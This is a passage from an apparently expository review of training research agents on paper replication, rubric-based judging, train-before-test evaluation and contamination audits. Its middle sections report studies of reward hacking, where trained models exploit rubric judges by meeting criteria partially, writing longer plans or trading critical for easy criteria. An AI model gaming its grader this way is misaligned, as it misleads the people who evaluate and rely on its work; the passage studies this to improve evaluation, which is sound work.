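| Feature | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Machine learning | Machine learning applied to science |
| Task | Recreate a missing figure | The same |
| Time limit | 30 minutes, later 60 | 60 minutes |
| Hardware | A seventh of one GPU | The same |
| Coding tool | GPT-5.4 mini, later GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
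| Judge | GPT-5.5 with rubrics by Claude Opus 4.7 | The same |

On the ladder of closeness described earlier, this is like moving to another competition of the same kind. An agent that has learned to plan a one-hour experiment from a caption can use that skill in both columns. Falck and colleagues conclude that Faraday learned a transferable approach to replication. That is reasonable for one-hour figure tasks, but the experiment doesn't test whether Faraday would be better at choosing a question or running a month-long project.

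They also tried longer experiments, using eight figures from papers outside the training set and allowing up to eight hours and eight GPUs for each. Faraday beat Claude on five of the eight, with one attempt each. If the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still win at least five about 36% of the time, so this result is little evidence about which agent is better.

### Had the models already read the papers?

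Many of the papers are famous, and Falck and colleagues accept in an appendix that some of them, including their figures, must have been in the models' pretraining data. They don't consider this a serious problem because nobody recorded the step-by-step work behind the original figures, so no model can have memorized it, and because the original experiments often had very different time and hardware limits. They removed the figures mainly to keep the agent focused on the experiment and to make copying easier to detect.

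This is convincing about the exact process but less so about the method. Programmers have published many implementations of techniques such as dropout and the Adam optimizer, both of which appear in Replica, and a model may have memorized some of them. Every agent did worse on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training data contained less about them, though newer experiments also tend to need more computing power.

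However, memory of the papers is a poor explanation for Faraday's lead over GPT-5.5, since Faraday uses GPT-5.5 for the programming and its untrained version had been exposed to the same papers. Memory matters more for predicting how well Faraday would do on a method nobody has written about.

### What the human rankings add

Falck and colleagues also collected 117 rankings from 20 experts, all of whom had a PhD or were working towards one. The experts saw each agent's code, record of work and figure, but did not know which agent had produced them.

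In 76 of the rankings, an expert ranked six attempts at a task. To test whether the rubric judge was closer to human opinion than a simpler judge that used the same prompt for every task, the team picked ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed strongly. Where the judges ordered a pair of attempts differently, the experts agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.109).

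The team measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2:

| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge and experts | 0.19 | About 60% |
| Simpler judge and experts | 0.15 | About 58% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two readings by the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |

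The rubric judge is much more consistent than the experts, but it could still be wrong. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary tasks, since the team deliberately chose contentious ones. Even so, the experts agreed so little that a single ranking is weak evidence of quality.

The other 41 rankings compared Faraday with Claude and GPT-5.5. Experts put Faraday first in 29 (71%), far more than chance. But the team only used sets of attempts in which the judge had already scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both rivals. The result shows that experts usually agree with the judge when it scores Faraday much higher. As Falck and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show that experts prefer Faraday on average.

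The same caution applies to the team's examples of Faraday's rigour, which it found by looking where Faraday's lead was largest. In one, a task about an agent that learns skills in the game Minecraft, Faraday ran the learning phase, while Claude supplied a library of skills written in advance. Across all the training tasks, Faraday only about matched Claude on implementation and integrity, and its advantage was in the other three parts of the rubric.

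### Can a model learn to please the judge?

Faraday never sees a rubric, but reinforcement learning can still adapt a model to criteria it can't read. Replica's rubrics differ in detail but share the same five parts, so some habits should raise scores on almost every task.

The revised prompt for GPT-5.5 suggests what those habits are. It includes instructions to use nearly the whole hour, repeat each experiment at least three times and include every panel of the figure, and a warning that a wrong number in the write-up halves the score for that part. Most of this is good scientific practice. The prompt didn't help GPT-5.5 much, so knowing what the judge rewards isn't enough to match Faraday, though Faraday may have become better at doing it.

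Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this problem on medical and scientific questions. They trained small open models with one judge, then had three stronger models check its decisions. They measured how often all three checkers rejected the training judge's decision that a model had newly met a criterion. With a weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions, while with a stronger one it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion.

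A good judge can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Even after training with the stronger judge, graders using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, while graders without rubrics preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Averaging creates another weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. Suppose one attempt at a Replica task oversimplifies the paper's method but produces a convincing figure, and scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 on the five parts. A second attempt implements the method properly but gets a noisy result, and scores 0.6, 0.6, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0. Both average 0.8, although most scientists would trust the second more.

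Falck and colleagues suggest that their approach may be less open to reward hacking than a fixed metric, because the judge examines the whole attempt afterwards. The judge does have far more information than a program that checks a file of predictions. But its model and the five parts of the rubric are the same in training and testing, so a habit that earns higher scores without improving the work would raise both results. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a useful check: scoring the same work again with a stronger judge from a different model family to see whether the gain shrinks. The human rankings provide a similar check on Faraday, but only for attempts that the judge already favoured.

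### PaperGym and training on research plans

Papers can also teach a model to plan research without carrying it out. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 20,000 papers in computer science, physics and economics into planning exercises. The model reads a research question and proposes a method and experiments. A judge then checks the plan against ten criteria specific to the paper and some general ones.

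Wang and colleagues' main innovation is to draw each exercise's question and grading criteria from different parts of a paper. They take the question from the paper's goal and background, and base the criteria on its method and experiments. If both come from the same passage, a model can score well by repeating the question. For example, a question might ask for a method that copes with noisy data, and a criterion might then give credit for proposing one. A language model judged that 3.7% of their criteria could be inferred from the question, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in earlier datasets.

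PaperGym also uses its criteria differently from Replica. First, a copy of the model is shown the criteria, and the ordinary model is trained to choose words more like that copy does. Training with GRPO then rewards complete plans that meet the criteria. The team trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the computer science exercises. The 8B model's average over five benchmarks rose from 33.7 to 38.6, and the smaller models gained about as much. Two of the benchmarks used new papers from all three fields, so the gains weren't confined to the training papers.

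A language model graded the plans on all five benchmarks, and nobody carried them out. A plan can meet every criterion and still fail in the laboratory. The criteria also reflect the paper's own approach, so a good plan that takes a different approach may lose points.

An earlier project at Meta has better evidence from human evaluators. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30B model on plans in a similar way, and machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals. In early experiments, the model also adapted to its grader by writing much longer plans, which were likely to meet more criteria, and the team had to impose a length limit.

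PaperGym trains an agent to decide what to try, a part of research that Replica mostly leaves out. Replica trains an agent to carry out an experiment and respond to what happens. Neither lets the agent choose the research question.

### Does knowing the answer make replication too easy?

Falck and colleagues think an agent learns more from replicating papers than from improving a fixed metric. In their view, what an agent discovers while raising one score seldom applies elsewhere. A paper leaves so much unstated that the agent has to form hypotheses about the missing details and test them, as in original research. Because the time limit is short, the agent must also decide which parts of the experiment matter. Falck and colleagues note that many human researchers start by replicating existing results.

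But in a replication, a known result guides the work. Replica hides one figure, but the rest of the paper usually describes what it showed, and the agent may check its own plot against the text. In one of the recurrent-network tasks, the network at first failed to learn. Faraday stopped its coding tool from setting the network's weights by hand and found a training method that worked. This was good practice, but Faraday already knew from the paper that such a network could learn the task. A researcher with a new idea doesn't know whether a failure means that the code has a bug or that the idea is wrong.

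Replica gives an agent little practice at telling these apart. The team chose respected papers whose results mostly hold up, so an agent is usually right to keep trying until the expected effect appears. The rubrics reward honest reports of a mismatch, but Falck and colleagues say a larger collection would need judges and agents that can recognise when a result doesn't replicate.

Replication is hard even when the answer is known. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on reproducing results from 100 recent machine learning papers. The best agent reproduced 41% when the paper came with code, data and a trained model. No agent reproduced more than 15% when there was no code. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents evidently have to learn to use the guidance a paper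 offers.

Falck and colleagues tried to remove some of this guidance by having Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each of ten papers twice, once with a different dataset and once with a different claim, usually the opposite of the original. The judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of these 20 "imagined" tasks. The researchers see this as weak evidence of an ability to innovate, and note that they did not check the judge against experts on such tasks. It is also unclear what a high score means when the claim is reversed, because an honest experiment may well contradict the altered paper. For example, one altered paper reports that Adam trains just as well without a correction step that was found necessary in the original.

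Another option is to have the agent try to beat the published result. *NatureBench* (2026) does this for scientific problems, and *RSI-Forge* (2026) builds environments in which agents try to improve on a reproduced baseline. The agent doesn't know the best answer in advance, but it is again improving a fixed metric. Experts who reviewed RSI-Forge's environments rated them lower for faithfulness to the original research problem than for room to improve on the starting solution.

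### PaperBenchX and the missing test

A stronger test of Faraday would change the form of the task as well as the subject. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) offers a suitable one, with 93 replication tasks in 12 research areas, including antennas, chemistry and robotics. Agents have between 4 and 72 hours and must use the field's own software, such as electromagnetic wave simulators. They submit a program that regenerates the evidence. The evaluators delete the agent's earlier results, rerun the program in a clean environment and grade only its output against a hidden rubric.

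On Replica, the best of ten combinations of model and scaffold, GPT-6 Astra with Codex, averaged 59% of the available points but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results, meaning it earned more than 90% of the points on each. No agent fully reproduced the result on 71 of the tasks. Agents were better at setting up and running simulations than at showing that the output supported the paper's claim. On one task about coupling light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for running the simulation but 42% for validating the result. If training on Replica teaches general research skill, agents should improve at validation as well as at running simulations.

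Nobody has published such a test. Faraday isn't among the ten combinations, and Falck and colleagues mention PaperBench only as a possible test for a future agent trained on a wider range of tasks. Salunkhe and colleagues tested Faraday's untrained base model but not Faraday. Nobody has published a trial of a replication-trained agent on original research either. The largest developers may have trained their models on replication tasks privately, but a PaperBenchX score can't show whether that helped unless they also test a version without the training.

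That comparison is possible with Faraday because the untrained model is public and can use the same coding tool. The typical PaperBenchX time limit is seven hours, and Falck and colleagues estimate that Faraday can work for about eight before it runs out of room for its record of the task. If Faraday beat its untrained version on PaperBenchX, the gain could not come from familiarity with Replica's one-hour format or its judge. Testing skill at original research would require a different trial, in which both versions investigated questions with no published answer and experts assessed the findings without knowing which version produced them.

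## How can skill be separated from familiarity with the test?

Inherent can compare Faraday with the untrained model it started from, but people choosing between two companies' models rarely know how much each model was trained for the test. Train-before-test is meant to solve this problem by giving every model the same training for the test before comparing scores.

### Equal practice for 56 older models

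Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried this on 56 base models, which are trained on large amounts of text but not separately trained to follow instructions. The models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and the newest date from mid-2024, so the results describe an earlier generation. The tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

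The researchers divided the models at November 2023, because from about then developers' reports begin to mention practices that may amount to training on the test task. Scores also depend on the computing power used in pretraining, so the researchers fitted an equation that takes it into account:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | The model's accuracy on the test |
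| *C* | The computing power used in pretraining |
| *c*ₑ | The point, on the log scale, at which models start to do better than guessing |
| *α* | The gain in accuracy for each further unit of log *C* |
| *N* | 1 for models trained after November 2023, 0 for older ones |
| *θ* | The average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computing power |
| *r* | The accuracy of random guessing, such as 25% with four options |
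| *ε* | Variation that the other terms don't explain |

Before any extra training, the newer models' lead (*θ*) was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to about half a percentage point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

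After the practice, models with more computing power still scored higher, and the equation fitted the scores more closely than before. The older models had caught up by gaining much more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already had a lot of it.

To check the method, the researchers created an advantage and then tried to remove it. They gave practice to copies of some older models, and the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups had the same further practice, the difference was 0.6 points on each test.

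### Memorized questions or a familiar form?

Newer models might also have led because they had memorized MMLU questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). These tests are usually scored by calculating the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and taking the most likely answer as its choice. The model never sees a list of options. The researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's style, with four lettered options.

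| Benchmark | Gap in the usual form | Gap as multiple choice | Gap as multiple choice, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The gaps are between newer and older models with equal computing power, and those in the first and last columns are too small to distinguish from zero. A model that had memorized the questions should have had an advantage in both forms. The newer models led only when they had to pick a letter, so more practice with multiple choice is the better explanation. Conversely, when the researchers removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead almost disappeared.

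In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and found that the benchmarks then agreed more about which models were best. The average Kendall's τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This suggests that fine-tuning didn't mainly add noise, which should have reduced agreement.

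Among base models, those that better predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning also tended to rank higher after it, which suggests that fine-tuning revealed differences that already existed. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, now ranks models after giving them all the same fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice benchmarks, so agents doing long tasks may behave differently.

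### Practice without an answer key

Many tests have no practice material, and results depend on which material researchers choose. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

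Their own method needs only one solved example. It has two stages, both of which use GRPO:

1. The model practises a single question with a known answer, which teaches it what a proper answer looks like.
2. The model answers each of the test's own questions 32 times. The software treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it.

The model never sees the official answers to the questions in the second stage. It could still become unusually good at those questions, so Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves, and the scores were almost the same. The first stage is necessary for some unfamiliar tests. Without it, one model in a medical test learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because it was rewarded for agreeing with itself.

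Wang and Heckel applied the method to a 7B mathematics model and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the original reports, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points. After equal practice, the lead almost disappeared. A 3B model from another family rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, and a fine-tuned version's lead over it fell from 49.4 points to 5.75. These comparisons are a little uneven because the scores before practice come from papers by other teams, who may have used different prompts and settings.

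DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept its lead. It had learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that such training can produce lasting improvements. This may not hold for machine learning agents. Imitating stronger models accounted for much of *MLExpert*'s gain, but the 30B model that Zhou and colleagues trained by imitation did badly in a new scaffold.

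Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But the base models in their experiment went through hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, so they may have picked up some of the same reasoning habits as the fine-tuned versions. The experiment shows that the advantage took little training to reproduce, which doesn't quite establish that it was superficial.

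The effect of format is easier to isolate with much less practice. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and trained only ten lists of numbers, which the software places in front of every question. Training takes 80 steps, or about a minute and a half for a 7B model. In a post about the work, Erkan reports that the share of answers in the required format rose to 90–100%, while the share with the right content stayed flat. If a gap between two models closes after so little training, it was probably due to format.

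### Two agents with different histories

Suppose an evaluator applies this method to two machine learning agents. Model A's developer trained it on hundreds of Kaggle-style tasks, and model B's developer used none. The evaluator tests both on 50 new contests, trains both on the same separate set of practice contests, and then tests them again.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medal rate before practice | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
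| Medal rate after practice | 62% | 56% | 6 points |

The share of the gap that practice removes is

$$1 - \frac{\text{gap after}}{\text{gap before}} = 1 - \frac{6}{20} = 70\%$$

Familiarity may account for more or less than 70% of A's lead. The true share is lower if the practice contests taught B some real engineering, and higher if B needed more practice to become as familiar with contests as A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' method assumes that after enough practice, more makes little difference. The evaluator can check this by continuing the practice until neither model's score rises.

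To find out whether B learned engineering, the evaluator also needs a test that works like the audit tests used in schools. For example, B could be asked to find faults in prediction systems that companies already use. If practice on contests also makes B better at this task, some of what A's developer taught was probably useful skill.

Fifty contests would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that after practice A alone wins a medal in 16% of contests and B alone in 10%. The formula given earlier for fresh contests gives a standard error of about 7 points for the remaining 6-point gap. The true gap could then plausibly be anywhere from zero to the original 20 points, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that practice had left it unchanged.

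The Meta experiment comes close to this design, although Zhou and colleagues were testing a training method, not trying to compare models fairly. They trained three Qwen3 models on the same synthetic tasks. The 14B model had the most medals before training and the 30B model had the most afterwards, but each led by only one medal, so the change of order is weak evidence about which model is the better engineer.

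### Cost, tasks and the choice of practice

Giving models equal practice takes a lot of compute, even for tests with short answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of H100 time for fine-tuning and 400 for testing. Wang and Heckel's method takes less compute. With a very small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as testing alone, while fine-tuning on worked solutions took 32 times as long.

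Practice takes longer for agents because every attempt involves training other models. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each practice task and runs code 20 times per attempt, the most that Zhou and colleagues allowed in training. At their average of 196 seconds per run on ordinary MLE-bench tasks, one pass through 848 tasks would take about 7,400 hours. At 14 seconds per run, the average for their small synthetic tasks, it would take about 530 hours. The evaluator would have to repeat this for every model in the comparison, and the synthetic tasks may be too unlike the test to make the models equally familiar with it.

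Suitable tasks are also scarce. MLE-bench has only 75 competitions, so using 50 for practice would leave 25 for the test. Wang and Heckel avoid this problem in mathematics by letting the model practise on the test itself, with majority voting to decide which answers to reward. But they warn that majority voting doesn't suit code, and they haven't tried the approach with agents. Two good programs may make different predictions, and if most attempts rely on the same leaked column, voting would reward the mistake.

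The practice also has to match the test. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models multiple-choice practice, the newer models' lead on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, shrank by only a third. Most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the lead that remained after practice was no longer statistically significant. Similarly, an agent that practised only on tables of numbers might remain unfamiliar with contests about images.

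The training method matters as well as the tasks. In a second version of their experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained the models to imitate Claude's work on 60 contests before applying the same reinforcement learning. The 14B and 30B models then won six medals each. The 8B model won five medals with or without the imitation step, but the step raised the number of competitions in which it submitted valid files from 14 to 20. An evaluator who cared about reliability could therefore judge the same model differently depending on how it was trained.

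Outsiders often can't use train-before-test on the most capable models because some companies don't easily allow customers to fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for this and hope the method will give them a reason to change. The published evidence so far comes from open models, most of them small. The leading developers are in the best position to run such comparisons on their own models.

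### Is familiarity part of the skill?

Comparing models after equal practice may discount skills that users want. Skill at answering multiple-choice questions is of little use outside a test, but an agent that has learned to plan experiments, recover from a crash and submit a usable file before a deadline has learned part of an engineer's job. A company that needs an agent now should also care about what each model can already do. If its work resembles the contests, it should choose model A, which wins medals in 60% of them, because B's 56% depends on training that nobody has done.

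Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend using both kinds of test. Direct testing shows whether a model is ready to use, while testing after equal practice shows what it could do once adapted. In the example, B's developer could remove most of A's lead with one round of training. This matters to a company that plans to train a model on its own tasks, because A's lead may not last. It also matters to anyone judging whether A's developer has found a better way to build models or has just bought more contests.

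Splitting the practice into stages would show more clearly what A has learned. *State2State* (2026) trained agents to find their way around simulated environments without the usual tasks. This generally improved the base models, and adding ordinary task training afterwards gave the best results. An evaluator could similarly begin by teaching A and B to open files, run code and submit random predictions in the right format, with no reward for accuracy.

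Suppose this first stage raises B from 40% to 48% and leaves A at 60%. Knowing how to use the sandbox then accounts for 8 points of the 20-point gap. Suppose practice on real contests closes another 6 points, leaving 6. The first 8 points would be of little use to a company with different tools. The next 6 are harder to interpret, because practice on contests builds both sound experimental habits and tricks that suit the grader.

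### Other ways to change the test

An evaluator who can't retrain the models can change the test instead. Each change removes some advantages of practice and leaves others in place.

| Change | Advantage it removes | Advantage it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New contests in the usual format | Memory of particular contests and their solutions | Practice with the format |
| The same problem with a different kind of answer | Habits tied to the prediction file | Memory of the problem and its data |
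| A different scaffold | Habits tied to particular tools | Practice with contests in general |
| Work with no visible metric | Reliance on a score to guide the work | General practice in coding and analysis |

Fresh tasks are the usual remedy for memorization, but they don't make models equally familiar with a test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on GPQA, whose makers restrict access to its questions, and MuSR, which was new at the time. Users of the benchmarks had considered both largely free of leaked questions. Newer models still led older ones by about 1.5 points on each, and the lead disappeared after general practice with multiple-choice questions. New Kaggle contests would show whether an agent depends on remembered solutions, but an agent that had practiced on hundreds of earlier contests would keep the other advantages of that practice.

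Changing the format is closer to the experiment with ARC and HellaSwag. An agent could receive the usual data on house prices but have to write a program that values one house at a time, or a report on the houses whose prices its model predicts poorly. The new format may make the task harder for both models, so the evaluator should check whether A's lead over B shrinks, not just whether A's score falls. This comparison fails if the task becomes so hard that both models score close to zero.

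Running a model in a new scaffold tests whether it can work with unfamiliar tools. The test requires no training, so it is easy to run on closed models. But if model A's lead over model B shrinks in the new scaffold, A's skill isn't necessarily narrow. The scaffold may have helped B, as AIDE may have helped the untrained models in SandMLE.

The biggest change is to give the agent work with no visible metric. It might receive a company's files and a complaint that forecasts have become worse, without being told which data matter, and experts would judge its findings. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tests one part of this, finding the relevant evidence, by comparing tasks in a simulated company that existed before the tasks with the same tasks in environments built around them. Agents scored higher in the purpose-built environments, largely because they found the relevant evidence more often. Among agents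 that found it, 84.2% passed in the full company and 82.7% in the purpose-built environments. A contest that supplies exactly the right files may therefore not reveal that an agent is weak at finding them.

Evaluators can also ask agents what they have learned about their surroundings. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) asks agents 1,967 questions about 30 simulated environments and finds that success at tasks does not reliably indicate understanding. After a contest, an evaluator could ask an agent which columns would be unavailable when its model is in use, or for which group of customers the model performs worst. An agent that wins a medal but can't answer may have followed a procedure that happened to suit the data.

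## How can overlap between training environments and a test be measured?

Evaluators can infer overlap from how a model's score changes when they alter the test or, if they have access to the training tasks, compare those tasks with the test directly. Comparison methods range from looking for identical files to asking a language model whether two tasks are equivalent, and they can give opposite results for the same pair of tasks.

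The two tasks below come from the ladder of closeness described earlier. The test task is the contest about atoms, and the training task reuses its structure with a new subject. Real task descriptions are much longer, but these are one sentence each to keep the arithmetic short.

- Test: "Estimate the magnetic coupling between two atoms from their positions in a molecule."
- Training: "Predict the force between two parts from where they sit in a machine."

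### From identical files to similar meaning

A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one. If H stands for the set of hashes in a collection, the share of test files that also appear in training is

$$\frac{|H(\text{train}) \cap H(\text{test})|}{|H(\text{test})|}$$

Comparing hashes takes little compute and reliably finds exact copies, but it can miss reuse of a Kaggle contest. If two teams rebuild the same contest and each holds back a different random tenth of the data, their files will have different hashes even though most of the rows are the same.

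Text matching usually relies on n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. With Gₙ(x) as the set of n-grams in description x, a common rule flags two descriptions if they share at least one sequence of 13 words:

$$E_{13}(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G_{13}(x) \cap G_{13}(y) \neq \emptyset \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Thirteen words is long enough to ignore most stock phrases. It also means that changing every thirteenth word is enough to avoid a match. Jaccard similarity is more gradual. It divides the number of n-grams that two descriptions share by the number that appear in either:

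$$J_n(x, y) = \frac{|G_n(x) \cap G_n(y)|}{|G_n(x) \cup G_n(y)|}$$

Cosine similarity compares lists of numbers. If u and v represent the two descriptions, it is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

TF-IDF represents a text as a list of word counts, with less weight on words that appear in many documents. An embedding is a list of numbers produced by a neural network trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Embeddings can therefore be used to match a paraphrase to its original even when the two share no unusual words.

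These are the results for the two tasks. The TF-IDF row uses assumed weights of 0.1 for the six shared words and 1 for the others. The embedding row uses invented lists of three numbers, (6, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 6). A real embedding would have thousands of numbers.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | No data files in common | 0 |
| Shared 13-gram | One 13-gram in each description, and they differ | 0 |
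| Jaccard, three-word sequences | 0 shared out of 22 | 0 |
| Jaccard, single words | 6 shared out of 20 | 0.30 |
| TF-IDF cosine | 0.06 ÷ 7.06 | 0.01 |
| Embedding cosine | 36 ÷ 49 | 0.73 |

The only sizeable result from word matching comes from "the", "between", "two", "from", "in" and "a".

A language model can also read both tasks and judge whether they are equivalent, but its answer depends on the definition of equivalence it is given. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The machine-parts task is not a semantic duplicate, because an agent that has learned how machine parts interact still doesn't know how atoms do. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* also counts a task as contaminated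 if someone has renamed the things in it but left its distinctive structure and solution unchanged. Under that definition, a model could reasonably judge the machine-parts task either way.

*Gym-Anything* (2026), a collection of more than 10,000 computer-use tasks, rates the similarity between tasks on a graded scale. One level is for tasks where knowing how to do one "would directly help with the other", which seems to fit the pair. But the instructions also reserve that level for tasks that are interchangeable or where one contains the other, which does not fit the pair. *Gym-Anything* uses the scores to divide tasks between training and testing. If task A closely resembles B, and B resembles C, all three go on the same side.

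### What audits found in 2026

Several teams have published overlap checks on tasks they made for training agents. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares 13,565 command-line tasks with two versions of Terminal-Bench. It also applies the check to six older training sets and finds overlap in only one, TerminalTraj, where 0.5% of tasks matched one version of Terminal-Bench and 0.2% matched the other. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) checks 1,170 longer tasks in fields such as data engineering and AI research. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares data files, because its agents test hypotheses on scientific datasets.

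| Audit | Training material | Test material | Method | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | 13,565 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a lighter version | 13-grams | 0 |
| Hu and colleagues | 1,170 tasks | ALE-CM and three versions of Terminal-Bench | 13-grams and 8-grams | 0 |
| *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* | 1,535 tasks | 3,251 items from 12 benchmark groups | 13-grams, then a model's judgement of 190 pairs | 0 |
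| Xu and colleagues | 2,461 data files | 720 files from three benchmarks | File hashes and source names | 0 |

The audit of 1,535 tasks is the most thorough. It used TF-IDF, Jaccard similarity and shared mathematical expressions to find the closest pairs, and a language model then read both descriptions in full. The highest Jaccard similarity for five-word sequences was only 0.006. The model was instructed not to count shared tools, knowledge or common patterns of work as contamination. The audit is therefore good evidence that the training set contains no copies or close paraphrases, but it deliberately excludes the kind of resemblance that builds familiarity with a test.

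Xu and colleagues say their check covers only exact reuse of files and sources, and they expect datasets on similar topics to appear in both training and test.

### Why zero shared 13-grams says little about structure

Hu and colleagues also ran their code on pairs of tasks from the same benchmark. In ALE-CM, a set of 18 computing and mathematics tasks, only 2 tasks share a 13-gram with another task in the set. Tasks can therefore belong to the same benchmark without having a 13-gram in common, so finding none between training and test tasks is weak evidence that they differ in structure.

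Terminal-Bench gives the opposite result, also for a superficial reason. Hu and colleagues checked 22 tasks in version 3.0 and 18 in version 4.0, and every one shares a 13-gram with another task in the same version because they all end with the same instruction. A training task without that instruction could share no 13-gram with a test task that requires exactly the same work.

Single-word Jaccard similarity distinguishes the collections a little better. A typical ALE-CM task had a similarity of 0.22 to its nearest training task and 0.28 to its nearest other ALE-CM task. The highest similarity between an ALE-CM task and a training task was 0.38, above the highest between two ALE-CM tasks (0.34). The comparison is uneven because each test task had 1,170 training tasks to match and only 17 others from its own benchmark. Even so, the training tasks look much closer to the test by this measure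 than they do from the row of zeros.

The contrast is even sharper in *LegoEnv* (2026). None of its 5,465 training environments shares a 13-gram with AutomationBench, a set of 600 workplace tasks, while 58.5% of AutomationBench tasks share one with another task in the set. The gap is small when measured by embedding similarity. The median test task scores 0.72 against its nearest training task and 0.78 against its nearest neighbour in the benchmark. Interpreting these scores also requires a baseline for unrelated tasks. If two random office tasks typically score 0.70, a score of 0.72 would be little evidence of overlap.

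Text matching can also exaggerate overlap. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reports that one test has high similarity to the training data because its generic questions also appear there, where they refer to different material. According to the paper, a count of 13-gram matches does not by itself measure contamination.

### Tasks written from a benchmark's structure

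The hardest case for text matching is a new task deliberately modelled on an old one. Hu and colleagues sampled from a pool of real task specifications that included 82 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. For each sampled specification, they wrote a program that generates new tasks. They borrowed the original's "structure and difficulty only" and did not reuse its prompt, data, answers or grader. If they followed this rule, a text check against the original should find nothing, however much of the structure the new tasks share.

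Hu and colleagues didn't report results on MLE-bench, so this borrowing doesn't affect their published scores. It would matter if someone tested their model, TEV-27B, on MLE-bench and cited the lack of shared 13-grams as proof that the contests were new to the model. Meta's synthetic tasks raise the same problem because language models derived them from 60 MLE-bench contests.

Hu and colleagues also designed the training set around one of the tests they did report, ALE-CM. It covers the same seven domains, and they used the benchmark's released task specifications to describe what each domain includes. This is training on the test task in the sense used earlier, but it doesn't necessarily produce a narrow skill. TEV-27B's success rate was also 56% and 150% higher than its starting model's on parts of Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 that the training did not target.

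### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues studied the semantic duplicates of test items that text filters miss, and whether training on them affects scores. They call this training "soft contamination". They call it shallow generalization when training on duplicates of some test items also improves performance on the benchmark's other items, but not on related benchmarks.

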